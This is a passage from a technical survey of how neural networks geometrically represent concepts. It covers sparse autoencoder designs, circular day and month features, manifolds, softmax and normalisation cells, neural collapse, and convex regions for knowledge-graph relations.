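| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
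| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

Coverage is the only measure of containment, and random autoencoders score far higher on it than trained ones. The dictionaries had twice as many directions as the space has dimensions, and 2n random directions in n dimensions have an even chance of generating a cone that fills the whole space. On a line, for example, two random directions point opposite ways half the time. Such a cone contains every concept, so containment in it gives no information about any particular one.

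Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage means little unless the other measures are also high. On ImageNet, the trained autoencoders score clearly higher on those measures. On the bird photographs, their advantage is small, and random weights predict the bottleneck's scores almost as well as learned weights do.

Coverage also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. On DINOv2's activations for the bird photographs, it ranged from 0.14 for a design with a fixed number of active features to 0.75 for designs without such a limit. The network was the same each time, so the differences come from the autoencoders.

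### What each design can find

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain why the choice of autoencoder matters. A feature can stand for one concept only if the region where it is active matches the concept's shape, and the encoder's formula limits the shapes that region can take.

In a ReLU autoencoder, each feature is active on a half-space. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores. The region where a feature is active is then a union of pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in angle. A top-k autoencoder also gives every concept the same number of features, however many dimensions the concept occupies.

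Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative called SpaDE, which compares an activation with learned example points. Closer points get more weight, and the weights sum to 1. SpaDE's reconstructions therefore lie within a bounded hull, and its features suit concepts that can be told apart by distance.

The first test of the designs used clusters of points in the plane, some close to the origin and surrounded by others. In one dimension, if three concepts sit at −3, 1 and 3, any half-line containing 1 also contains −3 or 3, so no half-line can isolate the middle concept. The best ReLU feature reached an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but only about 0.5 for a surrounded one. SpaDE reached 1 for both.

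The next test used five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. The top-k autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more features for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues made these clusters to violate the assumptions of particular designs, so the failures confirm the theory but don't show how common such concepts are. They also tested real activations. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had a feature for each part of speech that matched it perfectly, and the ReLU features matched less well. On DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE had the best-matching features, with perfect scores for a few classes such as "tench" and "gas pump". All these concepts exclude one another, which suits a method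 based on distance. Attributes that cut across classes, such as "striped", would be a harder test.

A ReLU autoencoder can represent more shapes if several features together stand for one concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied the region where all the features in a chosen set are active in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). This region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. They proved that one feature can separate a concept from the rest of the data exactly when the concept's convex hull shares no points with the convex hull of the rest, including that hull's boundary. Several features can separate the concept whenever its hull contains no outside examples and no limit points of outside examples.

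The striped animals of the first section show the difference. The segment from the tigers at (1, 1) to the zebras at (−1, −1) crosses the segment from the lions to the cows, so no single feature can separate the striped animals from the others. Two features together can, because neither the lions nor the cows lie on the segment between the tigers and the zebras. If one feature is active where x₁ − x₂ < 1 and the other where x₂ − x₁ < 1, both are active only for the tigers and zebras.

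Trained autoencoders showed the same effect. Combining seven ReLU features raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.89 for a surrounded cluster in the plane, and combining five raised it from 0.45 to 0.77 for "tench" in image activations.

The results for subsumption were worse. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using labels for the first letters of a word. These labels are nested, since every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each label, they chose the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the label's examples. The region of the narrower label's feature lay inside that of the broader label's feature in only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs. In 39% of pairs the same feature was chosen for both labels, and in 29% neither feature's region contained the other's.

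Starting from the features gave better results. When a feature's examples mostly fell inside those of a broader but still fairly specific feature, the pair matched a real "is a kind of" relation 70% of the time. Features for Reuters and CNN, for example, fell under one for news media. However, 87% of features fell only under very broad ones. An autoencoder's regions therefore contain parts of a hierarchy, but looking up two human concepts and comparing their features is an unreliable way to check whether one subsumes the other.

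### Circles and cyclic order

Language models represent some concepts as circles, which are neither regions nor cones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and examined the shape of the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order.

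A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. On a circle, the horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to two values, so the coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated.

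A circle supports arithmetic that wraps around. Suppose the days are numbered from Monday = 0, and day a sits at the angle 360a/7 degrees. Moving forward b days then means rotating by 360b/7 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees, and adding three days (154 degrees) gives 411 degrees, which is the same as 51 degrees, or Tuesday. A single direction can order the days from Monday to Sunday, but it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive days.

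When the days of the week lie on a circle, a half-space can still pick out any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but not Monday and Thursday alone. "Between" becomes ambiguous, because there are two ways round from Monday to Thursday. The straight-line midpoint of two days lies inside the circle, where there is no day.

Engels and colleagues also found that the feature's strength varied and appeared as the circle's radius. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. The cone would be hollow and therefore not convex, so the logic of the previous section doesn't apply to it.

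To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved an activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the other day's entire activation. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the activation's angle on the circle.

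GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a suitable geometry without being able to compute with it.

Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the successful models, does not rotate the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. A circle for the input month is present where the model reads "August". At the end of the question, the sum forms at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

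Swapping activations between questions gave the strongest evidence. Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum. The model then output the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Moving the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to produce "February".

The addition itself uses circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 has the same position as 4 on the circle with period 10, and the same position as every even number on the circle with period 2. Together the circles identify the sum. Twenty-eight neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

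The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day or month the model started from, and Feucht and colleagues traced what the model did next. The model can store the month on a circle even if it adds in base 10. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 back into February, and other models may use different methods.

### Curved manifolds in many pieces

A circle is a manifold, meaning a curve or surface that looks nearly flat close up. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, including ones for age, temperature and colour. The colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from one value to another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

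Manifolds allow reasoning about order and about what lies between two values, provided that "between" means along the manifold.

An autoencoder can represent a manifold with a small set of features that it reuses for every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Because the feature weights are non-negative, capture can require more features than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For example, two directions span a plane, but their non-negative sums fill only a wedge, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Alternatively, the autoencoder can use different features for different stretches of the manifold.

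In tests, autoencoders captured artificial manifolds best with an intermediate number of active features. In Llama-3.1-8B, five types of autoencoder all spread each manifold over many overlapping features. For the years, no single feature revealed the curve. Some fired on years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade.

Enough short straight pieces can closely approximate any curve, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even where the network represents a concept as a curve. Good reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence that networks represent concepts as directions than is commonly argued. Overlapping pieces can also tile the same curve in many ways, which may help explain why features differ between training runs.

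Bhalla and colleagues recovered some manifolds by grouping features that fired together or excluded each other. Grouping features by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well, because features that cover neighbouring parts of a manifold need not point the same way. The new grouping also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

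### Clusters with local directions

*From Directions to Regions*, by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), replaces the dictionary with a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a few directions of its own, along which its members vary. The method describes each activation by its cluster and its distance from the centre along each of that cluster's directions. Several flat clusters placed end to end can approximate a curve.

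Such a mixture supports reasoning by degrees because it gives the probability that an activation belongs to each cluster. Suppose two equally common clusters in one dimension have centres at 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. At an activation of 1, the first cluster's bell curve is about 55 times as high as the second's (e^(−0.5) against e^(−4.5)), so the activation has a 98% probability of belonging to the first cluster. A sparse autoencoder's weights cannot be interpreted as probabilities of this kind.

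Shafran and colleagues fitted large mixtures to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. In tests of locating concepts, the mixtures beat other methods that use no labels and were competitive with methods that use them. They often steered the models' output better than sparse autoencoders. This makes regions with local directions a useful description, though a good fit from many clusters is weak evidence that the network uses clusters.

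### Sums of convex hulls

Fel and colleagues' proposal for DINOv2 also starts from bounded regions, but lets an activation belong to several at once. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, example points called archetypes are grouped into sets such as animals, colours and textures. An activation is a mixture of animals plus a mixture of colours plus a mixture of textures, and the weights in each mixture sum to 1. The possible activations form the Minkowski sum of the sets' convex hulls, which contains every sum of one point from each hull. For example, the Minkowski sum of the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is a rectangle.

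This arrangement lets us reason about each property separately. In the rectangle, the first coordinate gives the position on one segment and the second gives it on the other. We can't separate the properties this way if the hulls share a direction. If both segments run from 0 to 1 on the same line, for example, a sum of 1.5 could be 1 + 0.5 or 0.5 + 1. Steering also changes under this hypothesis, because adding more and more of a "rabbit" direction eventually takes the activation outside the realistic region, whereas moving it towards the rabbit archetype stops at the archetype.

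The main theoretical argument comes from attention, which a vision transformer uses to combine information from different patches. Each attention head averages a set of vectors with weights that sum to 1, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. However, the averaged vectors come from the current image, so the hulls change from image to image. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a fixed set of archetypes serves all images.

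The evidence from DINOv2 is also indirect. Fel and colleagues found that the autoencoder's feature directions were more alike than they would be if the network had spread its concepts across nearly perpendicular directions. The patches of a single image lay on a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed positional information. A sum of convex hulls would produce this pattern, but so would the sum of curved manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use to model activations.

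The same dictionary contains "elsewhere" features, which fire all over an image except on a particular object. Classifiers trained on DINOv2's activations use these features. Each represents "not the object" with its own direction, which need not lie in the polar cone of the object's feature, so neither the complement nor the polar cone predicts this form of negation.

The convex hull of the seven days of the week is a filled heptagon, so a mixture of Monday and Thursday should be a legitimate activation. A circle through the days excludes such interior points. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the days at the heptagon's corners, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation along the circle towards Tuesday, so the curve describes this concept better than the hull does.

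## What the output layer, normalisation and training favour

Researchers had to fit most of the shapes described so far to activations, but at a network's last layer, the readout formula already determines the shape of each class. Hidden layers are less constrained, so the shape there depends largely on training.

### The cells of a softmax readout

A readout gives class j the score w_j·h + b_j, where h is the last activation, w_j is a vector of learned weights and b_j is a learned bias. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network predicts the class with the highest score. The cell of a class is the set of activations for which the network predicts that class.

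Every cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. The cell of class j has one half-space for each other class k, containing the points h where j scores at least as high as k, which means (w_j − w_k)·h ≥ b_k − b_j.

If all the biases are zero, every cell is a convex cone. The condition becomes (w_j − w_k)·h ≥ 0, and multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the left side.

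Suppose three classes have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no biases. The activation (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −3, so it belongs to the first class. Shrinking it tenfold to (0.2, 0.1) divides every score by ten, so the first class still wins. If the third class has a bias of 1, the first class still wins at (2, 1), with scores of 2, 1 and −2, but the third class wins at (0.2, 0.1), where the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

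In this example, the bias only moves the cones. All three scores are equal at (1/3, 1/3), and each cell is a cone with its tip at that point. A common tip always exists if the differences between one class's weights and those of the others are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are other classes. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions has enough, so subtracting one fixed vector from every activation would normally turn its cells into cones with their tips at the origin. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions has too few for this, so arbitrary biases would generally leave it without a common tip.

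An activation's length still affects confidence. In the example without biases, the probability of the first class is 73% at (2, 1) but only 40% at (0.2, 0.1). The activations that give this class a probability of at least 50% therefore don't form a cone. They do form a convex set, because the logarithm of a softmax probability is a linear function minus a convex one, and so is concave. This concavity also makes each class probability a graded concept in Tull and colleagues' sense.

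### When only direction counts

Most language models normalise the last activation before the readout. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every activation the same length. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Another method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates before following the same steps, and usually adds a learned offset at the end. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the Pythia models use LayerNorm, while the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

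*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) writes the score of token k after RMSNorm as

√d · w̄_k·(h/|h|) + b_k,

where d is the number of dimensions and w̄_k combines the token's weights with the learned rescaling. Multiplying h by a positive number leaves h/|h| unchanged, so the prediction depends only on the direction of h.

The learned rescaling stretches the sphere of normalised activations into an ellipsoid, so their lengths can vary, but in practice they vary little within a model. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measured final-layer lengths of around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300–330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the readout is linear, the vector of scores for the whole vocabulary must also lie on an ellipsoid (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025).

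In the space of activations before normalisation, every class is a cone, with or without biases, but biases can make the cone non-convex. If the third class in the example keeps its bias of 1 and each activation is divided by its length before the readout, the activations (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) have the same scores and both belong to the first class. The activation (−4, 5) becomes (−0.62, 0.78) and has the scores −0.62, 0.78 and 0.84, so it belongs to the third class. By symmetry, so does (5, −4). But their sum, (1, 1), has the scores 0.71, 0.71 and −0.41, so it falls outside the third class.

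Many large language models have no biases in the readout, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the offset in LayerNorm adds a constant to each token's score, which acts as a bias. Exactly convex cones are therefore guaranteed only for models with neither readout biases nor this offset, such as RMSNorm models whose readout has no biases.

Normalisation also turns the region a linear probe accepts into a round cone. A probe on the normalised activation accepts h if a·h/|h| ≥ c, where a is a vector of length 1. The left side is the cosine of the angle between a and h, so the probe accepts every direction within a fixed angle of a. For example, with a = (1, 0) and c = 0.8, it accepts (4, 3) and its positive multiples, which lie exactly on the cone's boundary.

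This cone is convex if c is zero or positive. If the probe accepts h and h′, then a·(h + h′) ≥ c(|h| + |h′|) ≥ c|h + h′|, so it also accepts h + h′.

*Screening Is Enough* (2026) proposes a language model that scales both the last activation and the token vectors to length 1. Each token's score is then proportional to the cosine between its vector and the activation, so its cell contains the directions closer to its vector than to any other token's. These cells are convex cones with flat sides because they are set by comparing the tokens' scores with each other rather than with a fixed threshold.

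### Token cells and Laguerre weights

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger describe the readout's cells in terms of distance. A Laguerre–Voronoi diagram extends the Voronoi cells of prototype theory by giving each centre c_j a weight ν_j. It assigns a point z to the centre with the smallest |z − c_j|² − ν_j, so raising a centre's weight enlarges its cell and shrinks its neighbours' cells.

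Ma and Wolfinger prove that the readout of a language model produces such a diagram, with

c_j = w_j/2 and ν_j = b_j + |w_j|²/4.

Substituting these values turns |z − c_j|² − ν_j into |z|² − (w_j·z + b_j). Since |z|² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value.

With zero bias, ν_j equals |c_j|², so the value at the origin, |c_j|² − ν_j, is 0 for every token. All the cells meet at the origin, and each is a convex cone, as shown above. At this layer, "a concept is a region" and "a concept is a cone" therefore describe the same sets. Directions are part of the same geometry, because the wall between the cells for "king" and "queen" is perpendicular to the difference between their token vectors.

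Ma and Wolfinger define a category such as "pet" as a union of cells. A union of cones is still a cone, but it may not be convex. In the three-class example without biases, "first or second class" contains (2, −3) and (−3, 2), but their sum, (−1, −1), belongs to the third class.

They also use the weights to order general and specific terms. Their domination score for "animal" (token j) over "dog" (token k) is ν_j − ν_k − |c_j − c_k|². Their proof shows that when this score is positive, the centre for "dog" is on the "animal" side of the wall between the two cells. They state that the cell for "dog" is then inside the cell for "animal", but this is impossible because the cells of a diagram don't overlap.

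With zero biases, the score simplifies to ½ w_k·(w_j − w_k). If w_dog = (1, 0) and w_animal = (2, 1), "animal" dominates "dog" with a score of 0.5, while the reverse score is −1.5. The score is asymmetric, as a measure of subsumption must be, but it can be positive only if the general term has the longer token vector. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the specific concept has the longer vector, although they whiten the token vectors first.

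For the token "Dogs" in the model Phi-2, the narrower terms identified using the score included "puppy", which is a fair answer, but also "furry" and "barking", which are not kinds of dog. The broader terms included "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals". Distance alone could not distinguish narrower from broader terms.

In a larger test, Ma and Wolfinger took words that belong under a general term such as "animal" and checked whether the term's score over each word exceeded its average score over random tokens. The table gives the accuracy in percent, followed by a random baseline.

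| Model | Animals | Plants | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73 / 51 | 88 / 52 | 72 / 52 | 59 / 51 |
| Pythia-70M | 92 / 54 | 90 / 54 | 56 / 54 | 45 / 54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57 / 58 | 61 / 58 | 75 / 57 | 65 / 58 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96 / 48 | 95 / 46 | 98 / 47 | 95 / 46 |

This test measures relatedness as much as subsumption, because a word such as "zoo" could also score higher under "animal" than random tokens do. Knowledge of animals also doesn't explain why the small Gemma-3-270M scores 96% and the larger Gemma-2-2B only 57%. Differences in token vector length may contribute, because a shorter vector for the specific word raises the score if its inner product with the general term stays the same.

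Another test measured how well a linear classifier could separate words from two categories. For animals and plants in Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1% with Ma and Wolfinger's representation, 12.1% with Park and colleagues' whitened token vectors and 14.5% with the last-layer activations that Xiong used. Across four models and two pairs of categories, Ma and Wolfinger's representation had the lowest error in five of eight cases.

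They credit the Laguerre weights for this advantage. But the weights enter the representation through the coordinate |c_j|² − ν_j, which equals −b_j. In a model without biases, this coordinate is zero for every token, so the weights cannot explain any difference there.

### Why hidden layers can differ

An activation at a hidden layer passes through further layers before it reaches the readout. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) derives the resulting geometry for networks with ReLU and similar activation functions. Each ReLU unit switches between two linear formulas at a hyperplane. The units of one layer divide its input space into convex polytopes, which again form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, and each later layer subdivides them.

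Within one piece, the rest of the network is a linear map plus a constant, so the part of each class that lies in that piece is convex. The whole class is a union of these convex parts and can have almost any shape.

To see why, suppose a polytope P consists of the points h that satisfy a_i·h ≤ t_i for every i. The function v(h) = Σ ReLU(a_i·h − t_i) is zero on P and positive everywhere else. If two polytopes have functions v₁ and v₂, their minimum is v₁ − ReLU(v₁ − v₂), which a further ReLU layer can compute. This minimum is zero exactly on the union of the two polytopes. Repeating the step adds more polytopes to the union, and the readout only has to separate zero from positive values.

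For example, if the intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, v₁ and v₂ are both 0.5 at the point 1.5, so the network rejects it. At 2.5, v₁ is 1.5 and v₂ is 0, so the network accepts it.

In Walker, Humayun and colleagues' *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a network learned to distinguish the inside of a star-shaped polygon from the outside, although the inside is not convex. Walker and colleagues also point out that separating two groups with a hyperplane at a hidden layer doesn't show that the network uses the distinction, because a later layer can map both groups to the same output. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee the convexity that Tětková and colleagues measured in the hidden layers of trained networks.

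Biases matter in hidden layers too. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λx) = λReLU(x). In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying a hidden activation by λ therefore multiplies all the final scores by λ, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. The activations assigned to each class therefore form a cone at every layer, though the cone need not be convex.

*Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes a related cone in a simplified convolutional layer, where every unit applies the same filter at a different position. If the filter's weights sum to *a* and the shared bias is *b*, then at the point (*t*, *t*, …, *t*) every unit's pre-activation is *a* × *t* + *b*. The units' hyperplanes therefore all meet where *t* = −*b*/*a*, and they form a many-sided cone around the diagonal with its tip at that point. The analysis assumes a single channel, no pooling,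 and image edges that wrap around.

In most current transformer language models, each block reads a normalised copy of the activation and adds its output to the original. Two activations with the same direction but different lengths therefore receive the same update, which turns the shorter one further. Suppose the update is (−1, 1) and the readout is the one from the three-class example, without biases. The activation (2, 1) becomes (1, 2) and ends in the second class, while (20, 10) becomes (19, 11) and ends in the first. The classes are therefore not cones at this hidden layer, although they are at the last layer.

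Ma and Wolfinger label a hidden activation by blocking attention to all other positions in the later layers and recording the token the model predicts. In their test prompts, Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, and the model must name the city of the Louvre. Models named one of the two irrelevant cities in over 90% of these prompts. At layer 20, the label was the correct city in 6–61% of cases, depending on the model and the city. The same activation can therefore belong to different regions depending on whether the later layers can still attend to the context.

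### Neural collapse

The readout makes each class's cell convex but doesn't determine where in the cell the activations lie. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues reported that image classifiers trained well past the point of zero training error tend towards a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

- The activations of each class shrink towards their average.
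- Measured from the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and form equal angles.
- The readout's weight vector for each class points towards the class average.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/(C − 1), which is the lower limit on the average cosine from the discussion of polar cones. Three classes are therefore 120 degrees apart, and 1,000 classes are about 90.06 degrees apart. Because the angle is always greater than 90 degrees, fully collapsed classes would lie in one another's polar negations, though very close to the boundary when there are many classes.

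The same symmetry also removes any hierarchy among the classes. If every pair of classes is equally far apart, "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "truck", so nothing in the arrangement indicates that dogs and cats are both animals.

Full collapse requires equally common classes, unambiguous labels, training that continues after the error reaches zero, and at most one more class than there are dimensions. Language models meet none of these conditions. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, over half of sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma, so no model can always predict the next token correctly from that opening.

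Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on these stories, which use 29,233 different tokens. With larger models and longer training, activations varied less within each class, the class averages spread more evenly over the sphere, and the readout more often predicted the class with the nearest average. However, the weight vectors did not align more closely with the class averages. Models closer to collapse predicted unseen text better, even when they differed only in their random seeds.

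### What language models keep

Collapse can remove structure that a network has already learned, as experiments with small artificial languages show. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers to output labels such as "red circle" and "blue square" from descriptions of a colour and a shape. Although the training objective treated all eight labels as unrelated, early in training the activations for two red shapes were more similar than those for items that shared neither colour nor shape. With enough capacity and training time, this similarity faded and the labels moved towards being equally far apart.

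Real language models do not complete this process. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) tracked how much of the variation in activations came from differences between broad categories of next token. In the Pythia models, this share peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5–7%. In four of six model sizes, it later rose by a factor of 1.5–1.8.

Abrahao also measured 14 finished models at the layer before the last. In all but one, which had unusual geometry, 79–91% of the variation was between contexts followed by the same token. Differences between tokens of the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between categories 4–12%.

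A theorem explains why some of this spread has to remain. Take a category with only two tokens, and let q be the probability the model gives to the first when it chooses between them. Since q is a sigmoid of u·h plus a constant, where u is the difference between the two token vectors, q can vary with the context only if the activations vary along u. Abrahao proves that the variance D of the activations satisfies

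D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²,

where q̄ is the average of q, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the length of u. If the context matters, I is positive and the activations cannot collapse to a point.

The corresponding bound on the variance along u held for all 286 token pairs tested, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum. The theorem also doesn't explain the largest share of the variation. Across categories, the information I was related to the spread between the average activations of different tokens, but not to the total spread.

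The same work corrects a common measurement error, which is to treat an average cosine near −1/(K − 1) among K vectors as evidence of collapse. Subtracting the overall average from the vectors makes them sum to zero. If they then have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the network has learned. Researchers have to check whether the individual cosines are equal.

### Wide margins

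Collapse concerns the positions of activations, but training also affects the boundaries between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the full statement of the wide-margin theorem that Uselis and colleagues relied on. When classes are separable, gradient descent with a logistic or similar loss makes the classifier's weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the separator with the widest margin.

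Suppose one class has examples at (3, 1) and (1, 3), the other has examples at (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), and the boundary passes through the origin. The weights (1, 0) separate the classes with a margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 1), which gives a margin of 4/√2, or about 2.8.

The theorem takes the activations as fixed. In a deep network, training also changes the layers that produce them, and the loss can approach zero only if the readout can separate the classes. *Position* (2026) reviews an extension of the theorem to some deep networks. It also reviews experiments on small image datasets in which margins kept growing after the training error reached zero.

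This pressure towards linear separability applies to the classes in the training objective, not to attributes such as "striped" that cut across them. It also applies less directly to language models, because ambiguous contexts prevent perfect separation.

### Concept regions during training

Tang and colleagues' *Capsule Lens* follows named concepts through training, including concepts that are not output classes. A capsule is a round cone cut off at both ends. It contains the activations that lie within a certain cosine distance of a central direction and have lengths between two bounds. If the lower bound is positive and the capsule has some width, it is not convex, because the midpoint between two different points on its inner surface is shorter than the lower bound.

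In the balanced tests from the first section, capsules scored 58.3%, barely more than cones, and limits on length alone scored 51.4%. Most of the little separation these shapes achieved therefore came from direction. Tang and colleagues also found that separation rose sharply in the final layers of several vision encoders, which they link to neural collapse. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found that it generally fell towards the later layers.

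The CLIP training described in the first section narrowed concepts only in the final block. It also rotated their central directions at all five blocks examined and shrank the range of lengths. CLIP's objective compares images with captions by cosine similarity. This may explain why the angles narrowed at the end of the network, since the objective does not directly constrain angles in earlier blocks.

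Later training changed much less. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images and text, to answer questions about pictures. The central directions moved almost entirely in the last layer, by a cosine distance of about 0.026. For comparison, directions fitted to two separate sets of 50 examples of the same concept differed by 0.014 on average across the models tested.

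Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems left most of 18 concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B almost unchanged. The clearest exception was "minute", whose angular width at layer 27 fell 16%, from 0.711 to 0.594. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the concept sharpening, but a few outliers could account for the change. The width depends on the single most distant of 50 examples, and in a separate check, ignoring the most distant 5% of examples reduced the average width by 17–29%.

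## Rules, spatial relations and probabilities that each geometry can express

Each shape that researchers tracked through training stands for one concept. Reasoning also uses relations between things ("Ann directed this film"), rules that link relations, and judgements of probability. Most work on representing these geometrically concerns systems whose designers chose the shapes in advance. Its theorems show what a trained network could express if it used the same shapes.

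### Relations as regions of pairs

We can represent a relation as a region by joining the vectors of the two things it connects. If Ann is at (1, 2) and Bob is at (3, 4), the pair is the point (1, 2, 3, 4). "Ann admires Bob" means that this point lies in the region for "admires". *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* studies which rules such regions can express, especially when the regions are convex.

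A rule becomes a condition on regions. "If x wrote y, then x created y" requires the region for "wrote" to lie inside the region for "created". "If x directed y and y has the sequel z, then x directed z" requires (x, z) to lie in "directed" whenever (x, y) lies in "directed" and (y, z) lies in "has sequel". These conditions apply to every point in the space, so the rules also hold for people and films added later.

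Some older systems cannot meet such conditions. TransE represents a relation as a fixed step. In TransE and most of its successors, whether a relation holds between two vectors depends only on their difference. Suppose that every wife has a husband who is married to her, and that anyone a wife is married to is a husband. If a wife is at q and her husband is at p, then "married to" allows the step r = q − p. The wife is then also married to anyone at q + r, so q + r lies in the region for "husband". Since q is halfway between p and q + r, it also lies in that region if the region is convex, which makes the wife a husband.

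A convex region of pairs avoids this. If wives lie between 0 and 1 on a line and husbands between 2 and 3, "married to" can be the segment of pairs (x, y) with x + y = 3. A wife at 0.5 is then married to a husband at 2.5, and he is married to her.

Bilinear systems score a pair (x, y) by xᵀMy, where M is a matrix for the relation, and accept the pair if the score reaches a threshold. If one relation implies another, one matrix must be a positive multiple of the other, except in trivial cases. "Mother of" and "father of" both imply "parent of", so all three would have the same score, up to scaling, with different thresholds. Every mother would then count as a father, or every father as a mother. Half-spaces had the same problem with dogs and cats.

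### Which rules convex regions allow

Convex regions can model any finite collection of objects and facts that obeys quasi-chained rules. In a quasi-chained rule, each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. The rule about sequels is quasi-chained because "x directed y" and "y has the sequel z" share only y.

In the proof, each object has its own axis and lies at distance 1 along it. The region for a relation is the convex hull of the points for the pairs that stand in that relation. No pair's point is a weighted average of other pairs' points, so the region contains no other pairs of known objects.

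This construction needs one dimension per object, and sometimes that number can be reduced by at most one. Suppose no flat is cheap, central and quiet at once, but one flat is cheap and central, another is cheap and quiet, and a third is central and quiet. If the flats lie on a line, the outer two share the property that the middle one lacks. By convexity, the middle flat must then have that property too, which breaks the rule that no flat has all three. In the plane, the flats can be the corners of a triangle, with one side for each property.

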